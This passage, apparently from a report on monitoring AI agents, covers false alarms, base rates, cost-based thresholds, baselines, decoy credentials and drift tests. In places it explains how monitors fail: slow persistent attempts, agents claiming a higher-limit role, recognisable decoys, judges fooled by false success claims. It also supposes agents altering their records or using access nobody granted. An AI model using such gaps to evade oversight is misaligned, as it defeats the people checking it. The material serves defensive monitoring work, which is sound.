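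Larger units help much more when an incident leaves traces in several sessions. Suppose each of the ten incidents runs through five of an agent's sessions, and the company responds only when at least three of that agent's sessions have been flagged in a week. It would catch about 99% of the incidents and wrongly flag one or two agents, a precision of nearly 90%. The improvement comes from accumulating evidence across sessions, as in Page's rule. However, the company would miss almost every incident confined to a single session, and an agent whose job is security testing could have three flagged sessions every week without any incident.

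Merging repeated alarms also saves work without improving the monitor. Erbacher cites a survey of large companies in which 64% of alerts were redundant.

### Choosing effects with few innocent causes

Axelsson (1999) made an earlier version of this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and advised designers to leave out any rule that harmless activity might trigger. For AI agents, that means monitoring for effects that almost never have a harmless cause, such as any outside connection from an environment that should be sealed, or the opening of a decoy record that no agent has a reason to read.

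Suppose such a rule catches three of the ten weekly incidents and wrongly flags one normal session in a million. It would raise three true alarms and one false one, a precision of 75%. A company could safely let an alarm this reliable stop an agent automatically. But the rule would miss seven incidents, so the company would still need a broader monitor to find them, even though that monitor raises many more false alarms.

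### Setting a threshold from costs

A precision below 1% is not necessarily too low. An investigation is worth making when the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the cost of looking. The company should therefore raise an alarm when

how much likelier the reading is in an incident than in a normal session > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

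Landy's formula is the version of this rule for two bell curves of equal width.

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 in staff time and a miss costs $50,000. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the right-hand side is 99,999 × 50/50,000, or about 100. The company should investigate any reading that is at least 100 times as likely in an incident as in a normal session. The monitor in the example flags 90% of incidents and 0.1% of normal sessions, so on average its alarms are 900 times as likely in an incident as in a normal session. Investigating the false alarms costs about $50,000 a week, but the nine true alarms save up to $450,000.

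Ewaschuk's minimum precision of 50% would be a poor rule here, where checking a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading. It makes sense for alarms that wake an engineer at night, because false ones are much more disruptive.

The cost of a miss should include only the harm that an alarm could still prevent. If an effect-based monitor raises an alarm after four fifths of the damage is done, a miss costs only $10,000 more than a detection, and the required ratio rises from 100 to 500. The base rate also matters. If a miss again costs $50,000 but there is one incident a week instead of ten, the same monitor would save an average of $45,000 and cost $50,000 to run. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that such a calculation may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are, which is hard to check. A company should at least try several plausible base rates before choosing a threshold.

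Coarse scores also limit how low the false-alarm rate can go. A language model that rates sessions from 1 to 10 can produce only ten different scores. If it gives 0.1% of normal sessions a 10, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-alarm rate of at least 0.1%, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out.

Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. Gao shows that a company needs at least 59 independent normal cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%. By the same formula, confirming a rate of 1 in 111,000 would take about 333,000 normal sessions with no false alarms. The result holds only while future sessions resemble the sampled ones. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new data.

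### When there are more alarms than reviewers

Companies often start from the number of alarms their staff can handle. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alarms an hour, the 1,009 weekly alarms in the example would take 84 hours to review, or about two full-time jobs. If each alarm requires half an hour to read an agent's session, the work would fill about 13 full-time jobs. A company with fewer reviewers can screen the alarms with a second monitor, raise the threshold, or decide which alarms to review first.

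Reviewers should rank alarms by harm as well as probability. An alarm with a 1% chance of revealing a $1 million loss has an expected loss of $10,000, while one with a 20% chance of revealing a $1,000 loss has an expected loss of $200. Reviewers should start with the first alarm, even though it is less likely to reveal a loss.

The probabilities are hard to get from the monitor's scores. Yan and colleagues found true and false alarms mixed together across the whole range of scores, so no cutoff separated them. They trained another model to rank alarms by how likely they were to be false, using sessions that people had verified as safe. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, this ranking found a third more false alarms than the best existing method of its type. The model estimates only whether an alarm is false, so a company would still have to account for the possible harm.

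Reviewers also don't have to act on every alarm immediately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise, because responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### How people respond to false alarms

These calculations assume that a reviewer treats the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested part of this assumption with 51 volunteers recruited at a university. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided whether to send each one to a senior analyst. Half the alarms were false for 25 volunteers, and 86% were false for the other 26. The volunteers were not told how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

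| | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in true alarms passed on was not statistically significant, and the base rate can explain most of the fall in precision. A person who passed on 78% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of about 80% in one group and 39% in the other, close to the groups' actual averages of 80% and 42%. The groups also made almost the same share of correct decisions, 75% and 76%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that frequent false alarms slow people down than that they impair judgment. It lasted under an hour, too short to show what months of false alarms would do.

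Hospitals provide evidence from real work. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used 210 hours of video to follow 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward, called for action. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient's monitors had raised many needless alarms in the previous two hours:

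| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model that could not adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, so the needless alarms may not have caused the whole delay. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* describes a later study of 11,745 alarms, in which only 50 called for action and the median response took 10.4 minutes. But when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, nurses responded in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Clearly labelling the most dangerous alarms may therefore preserve a fast response to them even when most other alarms are needless.

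Some professionals seem to tolerate false alarms well. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings from five American control centres that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the warning sounded. Controllers can watch the aircraft on radar, whereas a reviewer of AI alarms may have no other sign that something is wrong. The share of false warnings was also far lower than in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), where experts judged 313 of 315 warnings from a West African system to be false.

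### When people stop checking

RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026) argues that a monitor that is nearly always right creates a different danger, because staff come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. If a fraud monitor clears a bad payment, nobody reviews it, and the loss appears weeks later in another department's accounts. The article reports no experiment, but Anthropic found a similar habit in its test of approval requests, where people who had already answered many requests refused fewer dangerous commands.

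RTInsights recommends that someone outside the alarm team regularly review a sample of the cases the monitor cleared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same advice and adds that reviewers who see only rare anomalies may forget what normal behaviour looks like. Such a sample can reveal common failures, but as with Anthropic's transcripts, it would seldom include an incident as rare as those in the example.

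Simulated incidents used to test a screen can also show whether people are still checking alarms, and might keep them in practice. In earlier work cited in the intrusion experiment, people who trained on alarms of which 52% were true later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on alarms of which 12% were true. Both groups took the same test, in which 32% of alarms were true. Reviewers of AI incidents could likewise train on a set of cases that includes many real failures, even though nearly all the alarms they see at work will be false.

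## How a baseline of normal behaviour reduces false alarms

In Snowflake's review, 92% of the flagged sessions were authorised work. Many false alarms have similar causes that the company already knows about, such as Monday morning, the start of a sale, or an agent whose job is to test security. A baseline lets a monitor allow for these causes before flagging a reading. When incidents are rare, this can raise precision far more than catching a few extra incidents would.

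To build a baseline, a company chooses a quantity to measure, such as outgoing connections per hour, and collects readings from a period when it believes nothing went wrong. It then estimates the expected reading under given conditions, such as the time of day, and how much normal readings vary around it. The monitor subtracts the expected value from each new reading and raises an alarm only if the difference is too large to be normal variation. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* (Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues, 2007) describes searching for epidemics in the same way, by comparing observed patterns with those that models of past data predict.

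### Day and night

Suppose the imaginary company also counts every outside connection its purchasing agents make, whether or not the host is new. The count averages 100 an hour during the twelve daytime hours and 20 an hour at night. Within each period, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so the standard deviation is 10 by day and about 4.5 at night.

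An engineer who ignores the time of day finds an average of 60 connections an hour. The variance around that average has two parts. Ordinary variation within the periods contributes 60, the average of 100 and 20. The difference between day and night contributes another 1,600, because each period's average lies 40 away from 60. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,660, or about 40.7, and a limit three standard deviations above the average is

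60 + 3 × 40.7 ≈ 182

With a separate baseline for each period, the limits are 100 + 3 × 10 = 130 by day and 20 + 3 × 4.5 ≈ 33 at night.

One night the count rises to 60, which is three times the night-time average and almost nine standard deviations above it. The rise doesn't show up against the pooled baseline, because the pooled average is exactly 60, even though hardly any normal hour has a count near that.

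| Limit | Daytime hours with a false alarm | Night hours with a false alarm | Night-time count of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 at all times | Almost none | Almost none | Missed |
| 60 at all times | Nearly all | Almost none | Caught |
| 130 by day, 33 at night | 0.17% | 0.27% | Caught |

A single limit low enough to catch the night-time rise would set off a false alarm in nearly every daytime hour, about 12 times a day. The two separate limits catch the same rise with about one false alarm every 19 days.

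The time of day explains 1,600 of the 1,660 units of variance here, or 96%. In general, if known conditions explain a share R of the variance, the remaining spread is √(1 − R) times the original. Explaining 75% of the variance therefore halves the spread and doubles d′. By the delay formula, it also cuts the time to detect a lasting change to a quarter of what it was.

Comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks cut the spread of the new-host counter from 10 to 5. If the engineers keep the alarm at 20 hosts above the expected count, they still miss half of the incidents that add 20 hosts, but false alarms fall from one every two days to one every three and a half years. If one hour in a thousand contains an incident, precision rises from about 2% to 94%. These figures assume that counts follow a bell curve. Real counts reach extreme values more often, so the actual gain would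 be smaller.

A test on patient visits shows the same effect with real seasons. *Real time spatial cluster detection using interpoint distances among precise patient locations* compared a single limit for the whole year with a separate limit for each season, both set at the 95th percentile of normal counts. When simulated outbreaks added 40 visits a week, *Real time spatial cluster detection using interpoint distances among precise patient locations* reports these detection rates:

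| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit for the year | 42% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| A limit for each season | 16% | 33% | 33% | 15% |

The seasonal limits raised detection over the whole year from 11% to 24%, but they detected fewer outbreaks in winter. Presumably winter counts are high, so the single limit produced most of its alarms, both true and false, in winter. A seasonal baseline spreads the same allowance of false alarms across the year, which is an improvement unless winter outbreaks matter most.

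Finer baselines also need more data. If a company wants a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week, eight weeks of records give it only eight readings per baseline. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that compares each count with the average and spread of the previous seven. This is convenient when there is little history, but seven readings give only a rough estimate of the normal spread. If normal readings follow a bell curve and the company sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, with both estimated from seven readings, about 1.5% of normal readings will cause a false alarm, instead of the intended 0.13%. The company could get more readings per baseline from the same records by assuming, for example, that all weekdays follow one daily pattern.

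### What to compare a reading with

A baseline can allow for more than time of day. Companies can compare a reading with the system's own past readings, with similar systems, with a group still using an older version, or with what is normal for a particular job. Each comparison removes different false alarms and can hide different failures.

| Baseline | False alarms it removes | Failures it can hide |
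|---|---|---|
| The system's own history | Daily, weekly and seasonal cycles | Faults as old as the history |
| A peer group at the same time | Events that affect all the peers | Faults that affect all the peers |
| A simultaneous group on the old version | Anything that affects both groups equally | Faults that both versions share |
| The agent's role or task | Legitimate work that would be odd for other agents | Misuse that resembles the role's normal work |

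A system's own history is usually the easiest baseline to build, but it doesn't cover events that have not happened before. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a website whose visits from younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale, or a change in the data format that has corrupted the records. The company should ignore the drop if a campaign caused it, retrain its model if the cause was a competitor's sale, and repair the data if the format changed. It can't tell which of these happened from the number of visits alone. A monitor with access to the marketing calendar could at least account for the drop that a campaign causes. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers often record this kind of information only in chat messages or personal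 notes, where monitors can't use it.

Comparison with a peer group can remove the effect of a shared event even when nobody predicted it. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) applies this idea to sick leave at many companies. Its model estimates a usual level for each company while fitting all of them together, so it can pick out a rise at one company. The imaginary company could compare its purchasing agents in the same way. A supplier's slow website might make all of them retry their connections, but if only one agent's count rises, the website is an unlikely explanation. The comparison misses a fault that every agent shares, for example after an update to the model they all use.

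Keeping some agents on the old version helps separate faults that only the new version has from ordinary changes in workload. Suppose half of the purchasing agents switch to a new model, and each half normally averages 100 connections an hour, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between the halves then has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 100 + 100, so comparing the new half with a perfectly known average of 100 would be more precise. But if busy and quiet days also move both halves up and down together, with a standard deviation of 30, the standard deviation for the comparison with history rises to about 32, while that for the difference between the halves stays at about 14.

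Google's monitoring chapter lists comparing experimental groups as one of the basic reasons to monitor a system. The staged releases that Google uses to limit the damage from a faulty update already create such groups, although a release to 1% of users may produce too few events to reveal a small difference. The company also has to assign agents to the groups at random. If it gives the new model the harder tasks first, the comparison will show a difference that the model did not cause.

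Baselines for roles and tasks could remove many false alarms like those in the Snowflake review. Suppose a coding agent normally contacts two unfamiliar hosts an hour and a research agent contacts 30. A count of 20 would be alarming for the coding agent but normal for the research agent. The company should take each agent's role from company records, because an agent that reports its own role could claim the one with the highest limit. A role baseline also gives the least protection where an agent's normal work looks most like an attack. For example, an agent whose job is to scan servers could scan one it shouldn't without visibly changing its count.

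### The Farrington algorithm

Public health offices have used baselines like these for decades. A program has checked weekly laboratory reports in England and Wales since the early 1990s, using a method that the statistician Paddy Farrington and three colleagues published in 1996. By 2014 it was the method of choice at European public health institutes, according to Salmon and colleagues. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, set out how the original version judges this week's count of a disease:

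1. It collects the counts for the same week of the year, and for the three weeks on either side, from each of the previous five years. These 35 counts all come from the same season.
2. It fits a regression to them that predicts the expected count, with a trend over time if the data show one. The regression also estimates how much more the counts vary than a Poisson distribution would allow.
3. It reduces the influence of past outbreaks. A past count that is s standard deviations above its expected value, where s is more than 1, gets a weight of 1/s² relative to an ordinary week. A count three standard deviations too high therefore has a ninth of the usual weight. The program then fits the regression again, and repeats the process until the results settle.
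4. It calculates an upper limit that the count should exceed in only about 0.5% of weeks without an outbreak.
5. It divides the excess over the expected count by the distance from the expected count to the limit. A disease that scores 1 or more goes on a list for investigation, with the highest scores at the top.

The formula for the upper limit is

U = μ × [1 + (2/3) × (z/μ) × √(φμ + v)]^(3/2)

Here μ is the expected count, φ is the variance of the counts divided by their average, and v is the variance of the estimate of μ. For a 0.5% limit, z is 2.58. The power of 3/2 corrects for small counts having more room to vary upwards than downwards. If μ = 20, φ = 2 and v = 4, the limit is about 39 cases. A week with 45 cases scores 1.3 and goes on the list, while a week with 30 cases scores 0.5 and does not.

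Including φ and v prevents many false alarms. Without them, the program would treat the counts as Poisson and the expected value as exact. The limit would then fall from 39 to about 33, and the program would flag many weeks when the count was high only because of ordinary variation.

The original version still raised too many false alarms, so Noufaily, Enki and colleagues revised it in *An improved algorithm for outbreak detection in multiple surveillance systems* (2013). In a conference abstract the year before, they had concluded that the program used too few past weeks and reduced the weight of high ones too drastically. About 16% of normal weeks are more than one standard deviation above average by chance. Giving those weeks less weight makes both the expected count and its spread look smaller than they are, so the alarm limit is too low.

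The revision uses all the weeks in the five years, about 260 instead of 35, and accounts for the seasons by dividing the year into ten periods, each with its own level. It always includes a trend, because the results jump when a trend is included one week and dropped the next. It reduces the weight of a past week only when that week's count is more than 2.58 standard deviations above the expected count, which happens by chance in about 0.5% of normal weeks. Noufaily and colleagues also proposed a version that calculates the limit from a negative binomial distribution, a model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

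Enki and colleagues then compared the versions on twenty years of reports. With real data, nobody knows exactly which weeks contained outbreaks, so they separated each disease's history into a normal part and an outbreak part, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two back together. The result looked realistic, and they knew when each outbreak had occurred. For the 959 diseases with enough cases to test, they found:

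| | Original | Revised | Revised, negative binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weeks with a false alarm | 1.63% | 0.87% | 0.76% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Outbreaks of seven weeks or more detected | 83% | 81% | 83% |

At these rates, a team watching all 959 diseases would get about 16 false alarms a week from the original and seven or eight from the revisions. But the revisions missed a few more outbreaks, mostly short ones, and took longer to detect the longest. The average delay for outbreaks of 11 weeks or more rose from 1.3 weeks to over 2.4.

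Raising the original limit would also have reduced false alarms and increased misses. To check whether the revisions did better than a higher limit would have, Enki and colleagues scored each version on how well its estimated probability of an outbreak matched what had happened. Both revisions scored about 5% higher than the original, so the baseline had improved, though by less than the fall in false alarms suggests. Enki and colleagues had also generated their test data with a model much like the ones they were testing, which probably made all three versions look better than they would in practice.

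Even a mature baseline leaves many incidents undetected. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* tested a range of methods on simulated data and found none reliable enough to monitor a large system. The improved Farrington method rarely raised false alarms but missed most outbreaks, and the methods that caught most outbreaks raised too many false alarms. AI companies would also have trouble copying the Farrington method directly, because few have five years of comparable records for agents whose models change every few months.

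### Decoy files and credentials

A company can avoid most of this statistical work by monitoring events that almost never happen innocently, such as the use of a decoy file or credential. A decoy file is one that no task requires, for example a document whose name suggests it lists passwords. A decoy credential is a password or access key that gives access to nothing useful and that the company has issued to no one. The file server or login system raises an alarm when someone opens the file or tries the credential.

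The baseline for attempts to use a decoy key is close to zero at every hour, in every season and for every role. If an innocent program tries a decoy key about once a year, a single use is strong evidence of a problem, whereas the purchasing agents' night-time count has to rise by 14 connections to trigger an alarm. A decoy can therefore detect an agent that makes only one suspicious login, which would never be noticeable in a total count.

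Decoys can also show where an incident originated, which most effect-based monitors cannot do. If the company puts a different key in each agent's workspace, the key used in a login attempt identifies the workspace it came from. This works even if the agent has altered its own records, because the login system keeps a separate log.

The rate of innocent use depends on the type of decoy. Backup programs, virus scanners and search tools routinely open files, and an agent told to summarise a whole folder would open any decoy in it. The company has to exclude known programs from the alarm and keep decoy files out of folders where agents have broad tasks. Decoy credentials usually cause fewer false alarms, because a program that copies or indexes a key has no reason to log in with it. An agent might still try a key it finds because the key seems useful for its task. That alarm would be correct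 under the definition of an incident that includes near misses, because the agent tried to use access that nobody had given it.

The main weakness of decoys is that many incidents never touch one. An agent that deletes the customer database with its own valid password has no reason to try another. Adding decoys helps up to a point. If an incident has a 10% chance of touching any particular decoy, and the chances are independent, ten decoys would catch 65% of incidents. They would also produce ten times as many false alarms as one decoy, though ten a year may still be acceptable. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that ignores one stray password will probably ignore the others. A capable model may also recognise a decoy, especially if the company's documentation describes how it uses them.

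### When unusual does not mean harmful

A baseline shows that a reading is unusual, but an unusual reading may be harmless. Google's engineers advise against ever alerting people just because "something seems a bit weird", except in security checks on very narrow parts of a system. They also avoid "magic" systems that learn thresholds or identify causes automatically. They think an alert that interrupts a person should come from an easily understood rule and indicate a clear failure.

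Even with accurate baselines, a company that monitors everything it can measure can get so many false alarms that its alarms are mostly useless. Suppose it has perfect baselines for 100 unrelated quantities and sets each limit at three standard deviations above the mean. In any normal hour, there is about a 13% chance that at least one quantity will exceed its limit, so false alarms will occur in about three hours of every day.

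Google still uses simple rules to detect unexpected changes in the rate of user requests, because a sudden drop is a quick sign of a severe problem. Another common rule turns off alerts about slow responses from a data centre when engineers have deliberately moved its traffic elsewhere. This rule is a small baseline because it changes what counts as normal under a known condition. The disagreement is more about which quantities should have baselines, and how the company should respond to an alarm, than about whether to use baselines at all.

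Supporters of baselines can reply that a company should apply them to quantities that matter, such as failed purchases, wrong refunds or lost records. The company can also send urgent alerts only for those, and list other unusual changes for someone to read during working hours. Public Health England uses the Farrington method to produce a list of this kind. According to Enki and colleagues, the program produces it each week, and a team of epidemiologists discusses it before deciding what to investigate.

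### Alarms for harmful change

Some statistical tests are designed to ignore changes that are unusual but harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a test that ignores changes in a model's inputs unless the model's error rate rises by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. For example, a clinic may see many more flu patients when the season changes, but this needs no alarm if its diagnostic model still recognises flu as well as before.

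The test first uses cases with known answers to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the normal error rate. As new results arrive, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of the average error rate since monitoring began, and it raises an alarm when

lower estimate of the current error rate > upper estimate of the normal error rate + tolerance

Suppose the imaginary company checks 1,000 past refunds by its agents and finds 20 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 2.9%. If the company adds a tolerance of three percentage points, the test raises an alarm once the company can be confident that more than 5.9% of new refunds are wrong. A holiday rush that doubles the number of refunds and leaves 3% of them wrong would set off an alarm based on the number of mistakes, but should not set off this test.

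Repeating a standard significance test after each new result would accumulate false alarms, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use estimates that remain valid however often the company checks them. The company can therefore limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to, for example, 5%, without deciding in advance how long to monitor. The guarantee holds for any kind of change in the inputs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tested whether a network's error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. The only consistently harmful distortion was shifting the digit within the image, which looks like the mildest to a person. An engineer judging by eye would probably have worried about the wrong distortions.

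Averaging over the whole period makes the test slow to detect a rise in errors after a long run of good results. Suppose the refund agents' error rate jumps from 2% to 12% after 1,000 refunds. Even with no statistical uncertainty, the average would take another 429 refunds to rise by three points. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* shows a similar lag in its experiment with a question-answering model. The questions became harder at step 200, but the average error did not exceed the tolerance until step 280. Even with a second model's assessments supplementing the human judgments, the alarm came only at about step 500. A company can shorten this lag by starting a new test at regular intervals, as in Lorden's argument for Page's rule, if it accepts a limit on how often false alarms occur instead of a limit on the chance of ever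 having one.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related method detects larger rises in error sooner, as Page's rule does. A tolerance therefore delays detection most for errors just above it, which are the least serious of those the company has chosen to detect.

### Adjusting the baseline to mild changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adjusts its baseline to mild changes in the inputs. The monitor compares the size of each new prediction error with the errors in the baseline data. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so nobody could expect to make money by betting on its rank. The monitor places such bets with imaginary money and raises an alarm if its stake grows by a set factor. If the factor is 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most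 1%.

When the inputs change, WATCH gives more weight to baseline cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, starts to see more young adults. The baseline includes young adults, so WATCH can compare the new patients mainly with them. If the hospital instead sees patients much older than any in the baseline, there are no similar cases to give more weight to, and the stake grows until the alarm sounds. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds while the inputs look normal, the likely cause is a change in the disease, such as a new strain that is severe in children.

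In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless change after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's predicted ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The standard version of the betting test raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On image data, WATCH raised an alarm for severe changes in brightness but not for slight or moderate ones.

WATCH also detected harmful changes quickly, after an average of 116 to 190 readings on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. But Prinster and colleagues set that test's tolerance to zero, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods perform when a company wants to ignore small increases in error. The gap nearly closed on two of the datasets when Prinster and colleagues used versions of both methods designed to limit how often they raise false alarms.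 The reweighting did not add to WATCH's speed, since the standard betting test was just as fast. The evidence for WATCH is therefore stronger on avoiding needless alarms than on speed.

### When the right answers come late

All these tests depend on knowing whether the model was right, and a company may not find out for months. A bank learns that a loan was a mistake only when the borrower stops paying. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing answers with a second model that estimates how likely each prediction is to be badly wrong. The method sets a cutoff for that estimate using cases with known answers, then raises an alarm if the share of new cases above the cutoff rises too far.

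The second model can be inaccurate as long as it estimates higher errors for most of the bad predictions than for the good ones. In tests with artificial changes to four datasets, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error. The method still detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67% of the harmful changes, and 41% of the alarms were false.

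Natural changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census data in one state and year, then tested them on other states and years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful changes, but 2% of its alarms were false. That may suit a company with few reviewers, provided it doesn't treat the absence of alarms as proof that the model is working well.

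The false-alarm guarantee depends on good predictions not looking bad to the second model more often than they did before, which the company can't check without the missing answers. If a company used a language model to judge its agents' refunds, a new style of customer request might make correct refunds look suspicious and cause false alarms. A judge that accepts confident closing statements, like those in Advani's study, would instead rate false claims of success as good work, so the share of suspicious cases would stay low while the error rate rose.

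## When the baseline is wrong

A baseline reduces false alarms only while it describes normal behaviour correctly. It can be wrong from the start if the company took too few readings or took them during an incident. It can also become wrong later as the agents' work changes or people respond to a system's output.

### Too few readings

An engineer who applies Page's rule to the new-host counter has to estimate the normal average from past hours. With the correct average of 40, a standard deviation of 10 and a threshold of 5, the rule gives a false alarm about every 930 hours. If the estimate is slightly too low, ordinary hours look slightly high, and the running total adds up that error each hour.

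The table shows the time between false alarms when the baseline estimate is off by one standard error, a typical error for that amount of data. About one baseline in six will be too low by at least that much, and another one in six will be too high by at least that much.

| Hours in the baseline | Average estimated too low | Average estimated too high |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 hours | 3,300 hours |
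| 168 (one week) | 500 hours | 1,800 hours |
| 1,000 (six weeks) | 720 hours | 1,200 hours |

*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) simulated cumulative-sum charts that should each have given a false alarm every 100 readings on average. With 50 baseline readings, more than 20% of the charts gave false alarms at least twice that often.

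Averaging over many baselines hides this problem. The average of 300 and 3,300 hours is 1,800, almost twice the intended time, so the rule seems to raise too few false alarms. An engineer who lowered the threshold to correct the average would cause even more false alarms at every company whose estimate was too low. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average time between false alarms increases.

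Collecting more baseline data helps, but slowly. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that no realistic amount is enough to be confident that a standard factory chart will have close to the intended false-alarm rate. Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation* that charts that track the spread of a measurement may need several hundred or several thousand baseline samples. Earlier advice was to take about 75 samples of five readings each.

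A more practical remedy is to raise the threshold to allow for the uncertainty. In Gandy and Kvaløy's method, a program fits the baseline, uses it to generate many artificial sets of past readings, and fits a new baseline to each set. Because the artificial readings come from a known distribution, the program can calculate how far the threshold from each new baseline falls short of the one needed. It then raises the real threshold enough to cover 90% of those shortfalls. About nine in ten companies that did this would get false alarms no more often than they intended, and in simulations real changes took only slightly longer to detect.

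Estimation error seems to matter less when a monitor runs briefly. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) tested a chart for short production runs with 25 baseline samples and a target of 30 readings between false alarms. The chart achieved roughly 24 to 31 readings, presumably because a short run ends before a small error can build up.

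Many AI agents run too rarely to have a good baseline of their own. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports data from the vendor Arrakis Security in which about 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days. Some were abandoned, but others run monthly or quarterly. A monthly agent provides only twelve readings a year, so a company would have to pool them with readings from similar agents.

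### Normal behaviour that changes

Even a well-estimated baseline becomes outdated, so many monitors update it automatically. A common method is the exponentially weighted average, which moves the baseline a fixed fraction w of the way towards each new reading:

new baseline = old baseline + w × (new reading − old baseline)

If w is 0.1, today's reading makes up 10% of the new baseline, yesterday's 9% and the previous day's 8.1%.

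The imaginary company's purchasing agents spend $10,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the monitor raises an alarm when a day's spending is $3,000 above the baseline. One agent develops a fault and orders slightly more than it needs, and the excess grows by $100 each day. With a fixed baseline, the excess reaches $3,000 on day 30.

With w at 0.1, the gap between spending and the baseline never gets that large. Each day the fault adds $100 to the gap, but the baseline closes a tenth of it. The two effects balance when the gap is $1,000. In general, the gap settles at the daily increase divided by w. After 100 days the agents are spending $20,000 a day, the baseline has risen to about $19,000, and the company has wasted about $505,000. Random variation would still push a day's spending over the limit about once every six weeks, but the next day would probably look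 normal again, and staff could easily dismiss the alarm.

A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. If the company is growing and its legitimate spending rises by $20 a day, that spending will reach the alarm limit after 150 days, and half of all days will then cause a false alarm.

| Baseline | Alarm for the faulty agent | Money wasted by then | False alarms after 150 days of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
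| Fixed | Day 30 | $46,500 | 50% of days |
| Updated slowly (w = 0.02) | Day 46 | $108,100 | 2% of days |
| Updated quickly (w = 0.1) | None, except by chance | No limit | 0.3% of days |

The company can keep two baselines, a quickly updated one to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to show how far spending has moved since someone last approved it. The fixed baseline should change only after a person has explained the difference. The company can also track a quantity that growth doesn't affect, such as spending per order. This stays level when spending rises because the company is filling more customer orders, but the faulty agent would still raise it.

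Leest and colleagues distinguish natural drift, such as a change in customers' habits, from unnatural drift, such as a fault in the software that processes the data. A baseline should follow only natural drift, but an automatic average follows both.

Slow change is a particular concern with AI agents. Arora told The Indian Express that current monitors are especially likely to miss persistent attempts that never look dramatic. An agent can also gain access to more tools and systems over time without anyone rechecking whether its task requires them. The company could use the originally approved list of permissions as the fixed baseline and compare each agent's current access with it every few months.

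### An incident in the clean period

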